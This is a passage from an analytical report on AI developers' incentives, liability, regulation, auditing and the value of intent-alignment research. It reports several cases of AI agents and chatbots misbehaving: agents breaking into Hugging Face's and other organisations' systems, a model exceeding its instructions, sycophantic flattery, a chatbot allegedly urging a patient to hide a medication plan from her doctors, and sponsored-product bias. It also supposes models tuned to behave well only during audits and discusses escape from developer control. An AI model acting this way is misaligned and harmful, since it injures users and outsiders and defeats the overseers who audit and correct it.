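The first step has made some progress since then. Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies are not giving evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implied, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. No law yet requires the slower pace that the second step called for. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive asks for legislation that includes speed limits on AI's role in improving itself. To start, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable.

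OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. It wants shared standards so that more cautious labs don't fall behind, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). It also promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In the race model, publishing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the enmity between the teams and how much skill matters. Publishing would be more likely to help if the companies agreed on what safeguards each level of capability requires, because they could then see when those safeguards were due. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that OpenAI does not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist also admits that different labs calculate perplexity differently.

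Critics attribute these appeals to self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down. Limiting the pace of development benefits whichever company is ahead. However, Amodei's proposals would also bind Anthropic, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules, which a company seeking only protection would be unlikely to request. Still, a company can sincerely fear a technology and also benefit from the rules it proposes.

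### What one company can explain, and what needs the whole market

We can separate a company's own choices from the effects of competition by asking whether it would have done the same without rivals. OpenAI probably would have paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face even if it had no rivals. It has since had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and no company wants customers or courts to see that happen again. The same goes for shelving a model that exceeds its instructions. These decisions fit the report's earlier firm-level model, in which a company takes more care once harm becomes expensive for it.

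A company may set a launch date because of a rival's plans or because it wants revenue or publicity. Even a company without rivals might shorten its tests, as the one with the $50 million launch did. The reports about OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 therefore do not by themselves prove that competition was to blame.

Anthropic's decision to make pauses depend on its lead and OpenAI's request for standards that protect cautious labs are different, because both make sense only if there are competitors. To explain them, we have to look at the whole market, including what each company expects the others to do. In the two-team example, both teams would be better off if both chose complete safety, but neither sticks to it. Replacing one team's leader with a more conscientious person would help only if the new leader valued winning less or cared about outsiders.

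Anthropic's six-week delay is the hardest case to classify. The company lost time in a close race, no incident had preceded the delay, and the delay did not depend on rivals. It was meant partly to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. Even a purely selfish company would want to protect those. The delay was also meant to improve alignment, which is harder to explain as self-interest over six weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently had some room to be careful in 2026 despite competition, so when either says that it can't wait, it should have to say how long a delay it means and what it would lose by waiting.

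## What can make a harmful objective unprofitable

A firm that profits from a harmful objective has little reason to change it unless someone makes the harm expensive for the firm or takes the choice away. Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment will generally require outside pressure, and that this pressure could come from social norms, laws, markets or the architecture of the systems. So far, the main checks on AI developers have been users, courts, legislators and people inside the company.

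### Users who leave

A company loses revenue when users leave, even if no court or regulator acts. But this discourages a harmful design only if users notice the harm, blame the product for it and have a better alternative. The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 was easy to notice. The Decoder reports that people baited the chatbot by asking whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and it told one of them that he might be closer to that than he realised. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

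A few months later, the same kind of pressure worked against safety when protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying customers. More than 20,000 people have since signed petitions about the model's retirement. A researcher at Syracuse University found that about 27% of posts from the campaign to keep it showed clear emotional attachment to the model. A support group compiled roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. Someone in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to cancel a subscription because of it, so OpenAI could expect to lose more customers by removing the model than by keeping it.

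In an October 2026 lawsuit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medication and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). She died on 12 February, the day before OpenAI withdrew the model. The allegations are unproven. If they are true, she may never have recognised the harm, and she could have appeared in OpenAI's metrics as a satisfied, returning customer until the week she died.

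Users' leaving also does little to protect outsiders, which is why users' foresight in the numerical model lowered engagement intensity, e, only to 4 rather than the ideal 3. A teenager who quits a social network alone loses touch with the friends who stay, so leaving is hard even for someone who understands the harm.

### How liability changes the calculation

In that model, the firm earns 12e − e² per user and causes harm of e², which users do not foresee. If the firm expects to pay a share, p, of the total harm, its profit per user becomes 12e − e² − pe². This profit peaks at e = 6/(1 + p), where its derivative, 12 − 2(1 + p)e, is zero. Compensation moves money from the firm to the people it harmed, so it cancels out of total welfare if we ignore lawyers' fees.

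| Share of harm the firm pays (p) | Chosen e | Firm's profit | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 | 18 |

Only full liability (p = 1) gives the best result, but a fifth of that liability achieves more than half of the possible gain, so weak liability may be well worth having.

If one in five injured people sues and wins, and each recovers exactly what they lost, p is 0.2. Courts would have to award each successful claimant five times their loss to bring p up to 1, which is one argument for punitive damages. For a harm like political polarisation, p is close to zero because the harm affects millions of people slightly and hardly anyone could prove a personal loss.

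The payment also has to depend on what the firm does next. A fixed bill for past harm reduces profit by the same amount at every e, so e = 6 is still the most profitable choice. The firm will choose a lower e only if it expects to pay for future harm too, or if a court restricts the design.

Liability can even discourage a firm from investigating its own product. Suppose an internal study would help plaintiffs prove what the firm knew, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5. The firm's highest possible profit per user, 36/(1 + p), would fall from about 32.7 to 24, so it would earn almost 9 more per user by not ordering the study. Courts can reduce this incentive by asking what a careful firm would have known, as they do in negligence cases.

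Liability can also be too high. If each unit of e also gave other people a benefit of 12 that the firm could not charge for, the best e would be 6, but a firm that paid for all the harm would still choose 3. This would waste 18 per user. The problem is real for medical advice. OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. A company that pays for every bad answer but earns nothing extra for a good one might refuse to answer at all.

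### What courts have found, and what companies have settled

Plaintiffs have made the most progress against social media companies. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs have focused on features the companies designed, such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, so the jury did not have to decide whether either company wanted her to become addicted. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Meta has appealed, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found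 it to blame* (2026).

The award is tiny for companies of this size, but the case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar cases are worth. Thousands of similar cases are pending. If 3,000 of them ended in awards of $6 million, the total would be $18 billion. This figure is only an illustration, because no later case in the series has reached a verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with every company, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Meta and Snap then settled the case due to open in early November.

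| Case | Stage | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury finding; Meta has appealed | $6 million |
| New Mexico against Meta, over harm to children | Jury finding and judge's order | $942 million in total, and changes for young users |
| Other states and territories against Meta | Settlement, as a court order | Up to about $17 billion over ten years, and changes for teenagers |
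| Families against Character.AI and Google | Settlement | Undisclosed terms |
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases, California | Allegations | None |
| Eight state attorneys general against OpenAI | Allegations | None |
| California against OpenAI, over the Hugging Face attack | Allegations | None |

The New Mexico total comes from The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). It appears to include the $567 million that a judge ordered Meta to pay on 6 August, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called at the time the largest penalty yet in the litigation over social media harm. In October, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that case concerned misleading users about data privacy and hate speech rather than addictive design. Meta said it would appeal.

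The settlement with the other states is small relative to Meta's revenue. PPC Land (2026) puts the maximum at $17.2 billion over ten years, which some other reports round to $18 billion. Spread evenly, that is $1.72 billion a year, less than 1% of the roughly $201 billion in revenue Meta reported for 2025. Most of the money pays for past conduct, so its effect on future design will depend on whether Meta expects more claims. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that suits by individuals and school districts remain open, so Meta has reason to expect more.

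### The cases against chatbot companies

Character.AI, which runs a popular companion app, changed its product while facing lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. That autumn, the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, it and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. No court decided whether the chatbot caused any of the deaths or injuries. Legislators and regulators were also pressing the company, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

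OpenAI faces more cases, and they are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on harming themselves. The plaintiffs include the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and attributes it at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

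Some complaints challenge a company's choice of objective. One, over the suicide of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). To win on this point, the family's lawyers would need to show that a metric influenced the replies he received. Evidence that OpenAI tracked daily return rates would not be enough, because the company could have used the same metric and still produced a chatbot that answered him safely.

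The Wan family makes a more specific argument from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for how its models should behave. In the Spec, the ban on reproducing copyrighted text is a firm rule that users can't override, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority. The family concludes in its complaint that the company "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". If a firm had a fix available and did not use it, that is good evidence that it tolerated a harm. But copyright and medicine differ, since a strict ban on medical advice would also deny people useful answers. The argument may also lead other companies to publish less about their models' rules, since OpenAI published the Spec voluntarily.

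OpenAI's legal defences could lower p for the whole industry. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that OpenAI is arguing in three Florida suits over a mass shooting that ChatGPT is not a product. If courts agree, plaintiffs will generally have to prove that the company was careless, whereas under product liability law it can be enough to prove that a product was defective.

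State governments have started to sue as well. On 14 October, eight attorneys general each filed a case accusing OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe even though its design seriously endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety (tv3.lt, *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*). OpenAI replied that it had acted thoroughly and openly, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab faces. If Bonta wins, a company racing to release models would have to count some of the damage it does to outsiders as a cost of hurrying.

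### Rules about design

A regulator can limit the design without waiting for injured people to sue. In the numerical model, a cap at e = 3 gives the same total welfare as full liability, but the firm keeps 27 under the cap and only 18 if it pays for all the harm. A firm that expects heavy liability might therefore readily accept restrictions.

Meta's settlement with the states contains restrictions of this kind. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6am, and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, silence their notifications at night and during school, and offer them a non-personalised feed.

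These terms reduce how much the design can harm a teenager but mostly leave the ranking objective unchanged. During the two permitted hours, Meta can still rank posts by predicted engagement unless the teenager chooses the other feed. None of the new limits apply to adults. In an Associated Press article, *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026), a former Meta engineer was more critical, comparing the limit to a daily allowance of two hours of alcohol or cigarettes. The comparison goes too far if some use is good for teenagers, as it probably is for those who mainly talk to friends.

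Some of the settlement's terms also depend on Meta's competitors. If other platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. The settlement also makes $5 billion of the payout conditional on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Meta (2026) says the protections will be fully effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them. This claim serves Meta's commercial interests, but it is also true, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok.

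The table compares this court order with the main laws on addictive design, companion chatbots and frontier developers, and with the accord that technology companies signed at the White House.

| Rule | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | In force since February 2025 |
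| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks from their design, and have an independent audit every year | In force; preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Time limits and design changes for under-18s, with an independent auditor | In force; product changes due by late February 2027 |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | A protocol for suicidal users; reminders to known minors every three hours to take a break | In force since January 2026 |
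| New York's companion chatbot law | A protocol for suicidal users; regular reminders that the chatbot is not human | In force since November 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
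| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary; signed on 29 September 2026 |

The European rules come closest to regulating the objective. Article 5 of the AI Act covers techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a regulator does not have to prove that the developer wanted the distortion, only that it caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. It is unclear whether flattery that emerged from training on user feedback counts as a "purposefully manipulative" technique. The European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok under the Digital Services Act concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said that TikTok might have to change the basic design of its service. TikTok disputed the finding, which is not a final ruling that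 it broke the law.

The American chatbot laws mostly require safeguards but leave the developer free to choose the underlying design. The developer of a companion app could fully comply with California's chatbot law and still train its model to maximize retention. An earlier draft of the law would have required companies to prevent chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement, but legislators removed that requirement. California's frontier law addresses catastrophic risks, such as an accident that kills more than 50 people, so it does little about sycophancy or biased shopping advice. It may help with rushed releases, because outsiders can compare what a company does with the safety framework it published. It requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require an outside audit.

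President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House accord. It calls for an outside auditor, which California's law does not, but nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. In the numerical model, a promise with no penalty leaves p, and therefore e, unchanged. The accord could still have some effect if it makes each company more confident that its rivals are being careful, since Askell and colleagues found that such confidence can make care worthwhile. A company that advertised its compliance and then skipped the audit might also face a claim for misleading consumers, similar to those the eight attorneys general have brought against OpenAI.

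### Boards, charters and employees

Liability and regulation make companies pay for harm, while a company's legal structure could change what its directors are trying to achieve. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this requirement, so a user who became dependent on a chatbot could not.

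OpenAI has two further safeguards. A non-profit foundation appoints the board of the business, and a board safety committee can stop a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This commitment would matter a great deal for ChatGPT if directors apply it to flattery and emotional dependence, but it will not cover most decisions about retention and advertising if they apply it only to catastrophes.

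The history of these arrangements is not very encouraging. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute was about the chief executive, not a product, but it showed that formal control can have little effect when employees and investors oppose the board. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are weak evidence that legal structure made a difference, since an ordinary company might also have slowed down after its models broke into other organisations' systems.

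Employee objections have had mixed results. Neither the Model Behavior team's warning nor Zoë Hitzig's resignation changed OpenAI's plans, but Facebook's researchers persuaded the company to weaken the boost for reshared civic and health posts.

The clearest example of a product decision following a leak is from September 2021, when Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. About two weeks earlier, the Wall Street Journal had begun publishing stories based on Frances Haugen's documents. State attorneys general had already asked the company to drop the plan, so the leak may have been only one reason for the pause. A disclosure like this works by informing people who have power over the company, including customers, legislators and courts. California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but someone who revealed that a chatbot's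 retention target was making it more flattering would probably have to rely on other laws for protection.

### What outsiders would need to see

All of these checks depend on information that the developer holds. Users can see a chatbot's replies but not the metric used to select them, and a regulator setting a charge or a cap needs to know how quickly harm grows with e. Developers have good reasons to keep this information private, including protecting trade secrets and users' privacy, but they also have a financial interest in secrecy.

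Lawsuits can force companies to make internal documents public, but settlements often prevent this. The Straits Times points out that settling before a trial keeps those documents out of public view and spares executives from testifying. Meta settled with the states one day after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified and before Mark Zuckerberg was due to. The settlement included restrictions that a jury could not have imposed, but it kept the public from seeing the rest of the evidence.

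The auditor in that settlement will have access to relevant company data, systems, records and staff, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The auditor will report to a committee of state attorneys general, and the public will get summaries. The auditor won't have access to legally privileged material, such as confidential communications with lawyers. This protection is normal, but a company could abuse it by sending sensitive research through its legal department.

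An auditor who wanted to know whether a developer had chosen a harmful objective would need more than a sample of the model's answers. The essential records are:

- every metric the company used to train or compare versions, with its weight, the dates of any changes and the person who approved them;
- the sources of training feedback, including how much came from users' own approval and what instructions paid graders received;
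- full A/B test results for the versions the company rejected as well as the one it launched, with separate figures for heavy users, minors and people who showed signs of distress;
- launch records that name the decision-maker and include any objections, the original test schedule and the reasons for shortening it;
- proposed fixes that the company declined, with its estimates of their cost in engagement, revenue or delay;
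- research on users' welfare, including studies that managers refused or stopped;
- complaints and incident reports, with the date on which they reached someone who could change the product;
- targets that affect the pay of executives and product teams;
- contracts with advertisers and commercial partners, and the code that determines whether payments can affect an answer.

The dates matter as much as the contents, because they show whether the company tolerated a harm or had not yet discovered it. The rejected versions also matter, because if one of them earned almost as much and did less harm, the auditor can estimate what the company gained by rejecting it and what its users lost.

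Employees who know that an auditor will read their messages may write fewer of them, so an auditor also needs to be able to run tests. For example, the auditor could take two versions of a product that the company has already compared on retention, give each to a new group of consenting users, and ask them a month later whether they were glad of the time they spent using it. The company could not prevent an unfavourable result by keeping poor records.

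## What a harmful developer objective means for intent-alignment research

Auditors, courts and regulators try to change what a developer aims for. Intent-alignment researchers work on a different problem, which is how to make a system do what its developer wants. If the developer wants something harmful, critics can make three claims about this research:

- intent alignment is not sufficient for good outcomes;
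- better intent alignment can make outcomes worse;
- research on intent alignment partly subsidises product development.

Hardly anyone disputes that intent alignment is insufficient, but researchers disagree sharply about the other two claims.

### Why intent alignment is not enough

In a talk while at OpenAI, Christiano presented alignment as part of a broader project of making AI go well. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the boss wants, which includes finding out what that is and judging which questions are worth interrupting the boss for.

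If each of the two Marks had such an assistant, the dismayed Mark would want to know that his feed was polarising people, so a competent assistant would warn him. The Mark who carries on already knows, and his assistant would help him run the feed and perhaps draft his replies to journalists. A better assistant can therefore prevent specification errors, but not the harm a developer causes through willful indifference.

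Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, doubts that making the system serve its users instead of its developer would solve this problem once AI is very capable. To illustrate AI aligned with users, he imagines everybody waking up a thousand times smarter, and argues that many people would start exploiting flaws in society's rules that they now miss. If only Sam Altman woke up a million times smarter, which is his analogy for AI aligned with its developer, the problem would be an extreme concentration of power. A milder version of the problem with user-aligned AI already exists, since a chatbot that takes a user's side in a quarrel with their sister may be doing what the user wants at the sister's expense.

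Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "alignment". In *AI alignment topics*, a note about research he wanted to fund, Christiano defined it as building systems that "robustly advance human interests", which Mark's feed does not do. In *alignment introduction*, a text for people taking a course on the subject, Eth describes research that guides advanced AI towards its designers' intended goals, a definition that Mark's feed meets. A reader who hears about progress towards designers' goals can easily assume that it is progress towards human interests, and companies benefit from the confusion. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in Science, observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems.

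### When better control makes things worse

In the numerical model, the firm earns most at an engagement intensity of e = 6, where total welfare is 0. Welfare peaks at 18 when e = 3. The product in this model does exactly what the firm wants. If it instead achieves only a share, a, of the firm's target, then e = 6a, and total welfare changes from 12e − 2e² to 72a − 72a².

Total welfare equals 18 at a = 0.5 and 0 at a = 1. Research that raises a increases total welfare up to the halfway point. From there to full alignment, the firm's profit rises from 27 to 36, but the harm to users and outsiders rises from 9 to 36. If nothing else could go wrong, the public would be better off if Mark's engineers aligned the AI with the firm's objective only partly rather than fully.

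Intent-alignment researchers worry that a system that escapes its developer's intentions could do much more harm than boring its users, and this formula omits that risk. Let L be the expected loss if the developer has no control, and suppose the loss falls linearly as control improves, to (1 − a)L. Welfare is then 72a − 72a² − (1 − a)L, which factorises into (1 − a)(72a − L). The value of a that maximises welfare is 0.5 + L/144, capped at 1.

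| L | Best a | Welfare at the best a | Welfare at a = 0.5 | Welfare at a = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 18 | 18 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 72 | 1 | 0 | −18 | −0.7 |
| 720 | 1 | 0 | −342 | −65.5 |

When L is at least 72, welfare is negative for any a below 1, so full alignment (a = 1) is best. But full alignment only raises welfare to 0, the level people would have without the product, because the system then delivers exactly e = 6.

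An L of 72 is twice the firm's highest profit, or $72 billion for a service that earns $36 from each of a billion users. A 1% chance of an accident costing $10 trillion is a larger expected loss, at $100 billion. People who think uncontrolled AI might kill everyone will set L far higher, while people who think the worst failure is a rude chatbot will set it close to zero. The two groups can agree about everything else in the model and still reach opposite conclusions about alignment research.

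L also depends on the product. A companion app that departs from what its developer intended usually gives an odd reply, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems when they did so in July 2026. The worry that better control does harm is therefore most convincing for feeds and companion apps and least convincing for agents that can act on the internet.

The developer's objective matters even when L is large. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* argues that if safety is a "tens of percents thing" rather than almost the only thing that matters, people should care about the issues that remain after someone solves it, such as how society can use powerful AI responsibly. In the model, those issues are worth 18, the difference in value between a fully aligned system aimed at e = 6 and one aimed at e = 3.

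The case for imperfect control also depends on failures falling short of the target. If the firm aims for 6, welfare is 10 when it gets 5 and −14 when it gets 7. When the two errors are equally likely, average welfare is −2, which is worse than hitting the harmful target exactly, even if L is zero. Real failures go in both directions, so bad engineering doesn't reliably protect the public. OpenAI wanted a chatbot that people liked, and got one so flattering that the company withdrew it. In most cases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often when researchers told them to act only in the customer's interest.

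Better control can still do harm by making a dangerous system worth releasing, a problem Krueger calls the "ditch of danger". A firm has no reason to release a system that hardly does what the firm wants. As control improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy. The firm then has a strong incentive to release it, because most of the risk falls on other people.

The model produces this dip in welfare if L is 720 and the firm expects to pay for a twentieth of any loss from an escape. At a = 0.3, the firm would earn 18.4 but expect to pay 25.2, so it doesn't release the product and welfare stays at 0. At a = 0.5, it would earn 27 and expect to pay 18, so it releases the product and welfare falls to −342. Further research raises welfare, but it returns to 0 only at full alignment. Research that stops halfway would therefore do great damage, even though each step improved the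 system.

These results change if liability or a charge has moved the firm to a better target, e = 3. Then e = 3a, and welfare without escapes is 36a − 18a². This rises until it reaches 18 at a = 1, so better control always helps once the product is on sale. Whether alignment research benefits the public therefore depends partly on courts and legislators, who decide how much of the harm a firm has to pay for.

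### Whether the research subsidises products

Jessica Dai's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023) is the best-known version of this argument. Intent alignment assumes that someone's intent is known, clear and uncontested, which is rarely true of a whole society. In her view, companies avoid this difficulty by pursuing commercial goals, so alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise".

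Dai's main examples are RLHF and a variant in which an AI, rather than a person, judges the answers. In both, a separate preference model learns to predict which answers the judge will find more helpful, harmless and honest, and developers use it to improve the original model. Dai compares this to a focus group. She argues that it is easier to specify values for a generally useful product than values that would prevent a catastrophe, and easier to average people's opinions than to handle serious disagreement.

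She also thinks these methods produce a chatbot that sounds good but isn't necessarily good. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both described a shy, studious "Mei". One prompt given to two old models is weak evidence, but ChatGPT's later flattery fits her distinction well.

Dai finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main alignment research directions are so good for products, though she does not want the researchers to stop and accepts that their methods may help with real harms. The coincidence has an innocent explanation, because any method that makes a model do what people ask will help a company sell it, whatever its inventor intended.

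Christiano's own history supports both sides, since his safety motive seems sincere but the work became product development anyway. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he first wrote about RLHF in 2015 and started on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He wanted a basic method working so that researchers could build harder ones on it, including methods for supervising AI that people can't easily judge. His team polished its results until they seemed ready for production, and some of his colleagues then began applying them to products.

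A preference model is also easy to adapt to another goal. Irvine and colleagues used the same kind of component when they trained a second model to predict whether a Chai user would keep talking. The only essential change was the label, which recorded whether the user stayed instead of which answer a person judged better.

*Safety isn't safety without a social model* (Critch, 2024) makes a broader argument than Dai's. Critch writes that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who receives it and what they do with it. For example, an obedient AI can help its user build an unsafe one, and tools for understanding a model's internals also help developers work faster. He argues that progress on alignment almost always speeds up AI development, since companies use it almost immediately to ship products and build internal tools. He doesn't think faster development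 is always bad, but he objects to researchers who treat "safety" as a guarantee that their work will help.

A defender of intent-alignment research can accept every example and still think the work is worth doing, because a method can be open to misuse without being harmful on average. If disobedient AI is a much greater danger than obedient AI in the wrong hands, research on obedience helps even though some people will abuse it. This is the dispute about L again. Critch's argument is also weaker for some kinds of safety research. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack adds much less to the product's appeal than a method that makes the model follow instructions, although a company could still keep the results private and use them to get around safeguards.

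A subsidy also requires that someone else pay for work the firm would otherwise have had to fund. OpenAI was a non-profit when its RLHF research began, so charitable money helped develop a method the company later sold. But if OpenAI or a rival would soon have developed the method anyway, the subsidy was worth only the time it saved.

Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka disagreed. He estimated that ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off mainly because it was easy to use and people had not realised how good language models already were. He also thought OpenAI's other researchers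 would have used RLHF or something just as good.

Habryka and Christiano ended up closer than they started. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano was willing to accept a figure of that size. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka put it at 8 to 16 weeks. Later in the discussion, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, provided some evidence for Habryka's side. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that it looked commercially unviable. But outsiders were guessing at how Microsoft had trained it, and more ordinary training might have fixed the problem.

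These estimates measure how much sooner powerful AI will arrive. They don't measure whether the research made a harmful objective more profitable, and on that question the evidence favours Dai and Critch. OpenAI used preference training to make ChatGPT appealing, and later to learn from users' approval. However, Christiano has a good reply to anyone who concludes that researchers should have withheld the method. He compares withholding it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters turn against them. Such a strategy makes life worse for everyone now in the hope of an indirect benefit later.

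Money may also affect which research gets done. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* argues that work on making current models behave has displaced work on AI far more capable than people. Product work is closer to what the companies already do well, gives faster feedback, is easier for funders to judge, and earns money right away. One skeptical reader asked what evidence there was that current methods would fail on more capable models, and another pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse or redirect some requests. Even if current methods do work on stronger models, companies have the least reason to fund research that would reduce harm to outsiders without improving the product, so outside money for that research would be least likely to subsidize them.

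### The case for a narrow definition

Christiano's definition leaves out the question of what the principal should want because he thought the excluded problems were much less urgent and probably needed totally different techniques. He also wanted a term that would separate the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its principal wants from problems such as understanding what humans want.

He seems right about the techniques. Jury verdicts and court-ordered time limits are among the measures that have made harmful objectives less profitable. Machine-learning researchers have no special skill in these, and a definition of alignment that covered them would make it very hard to say whether an experiment had worked. Safety engineers face a similar choice. *Risk of What* argues that they should extend "safety" to psychological harm, partly because of evidence from social media, but not to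 systemic harm as such. Otherwise, engineers would have to guard against many bad outcomes that their methods can't assess. By that standard, a user's distress would count as a safety problem, but political polarisation probably would not.

The argument about urgency is weaker. It holds for AI powerful enough to make L enormous, but Facebook's ranking formula and ChatGPT's flattery affected people before anyone had built such a system. A company that learns to profit from a harmful objective may also keep it as its systems grow more powerful.

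The narrow definition also leaves "what H wants" unclear. Christiano calls this phrase even more problematic than "trying" and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. It is harder to clarify when H is a company. In April 2025, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had misgivings about HH, while the people who approved it trusted the A/B tests. Whether HH was aligned with OpenAI depends on whose wishes counted as OpenAI's.

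A better defence of the research than urgency is that nobody can reliably give a system any goal, good or bad, without it. Every reform of the developer's objective therefore needs some intent alignment to have any effect on the product. If a court orders a company to stop its chatbot from encouraging dependence, its engineers have to be able to make it stop. A start-up that sincerely wants e = 3 needs the same ability.

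Better control should also make it easier to hold a firm responsible. When a system behaves unpredictably, its developer can plausibly say that nobody chose the harm. Critch and Russell's fictional X-corp escapes blame partly because the auditors can't understand its testing system. If developers could reliably steer their models, a harmful behaviour that lasted for months would be strong evidence that they had accepted it. Courts could ask who set the target and when, and would have less need to settle technical disputes over what the model had learned.

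Better control over models helps people hold firms to account only if outsiders, such as regulators and courts, can see from a firm's records which objective it chose. A developer with excellent control could also train a model to behave perfectly during an audit, or to flatter only the users least likely to complain. The therapy chatbot treated 98% of simulated users well, and their testimony would have helped the company. Without access to the records, the public may gain less from better control than the firm does. Poor control doesn't always protect a firm either, since product liability law can hold it responsible for a defect it never chose.

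### Whether sycophancy is a defect or a decision

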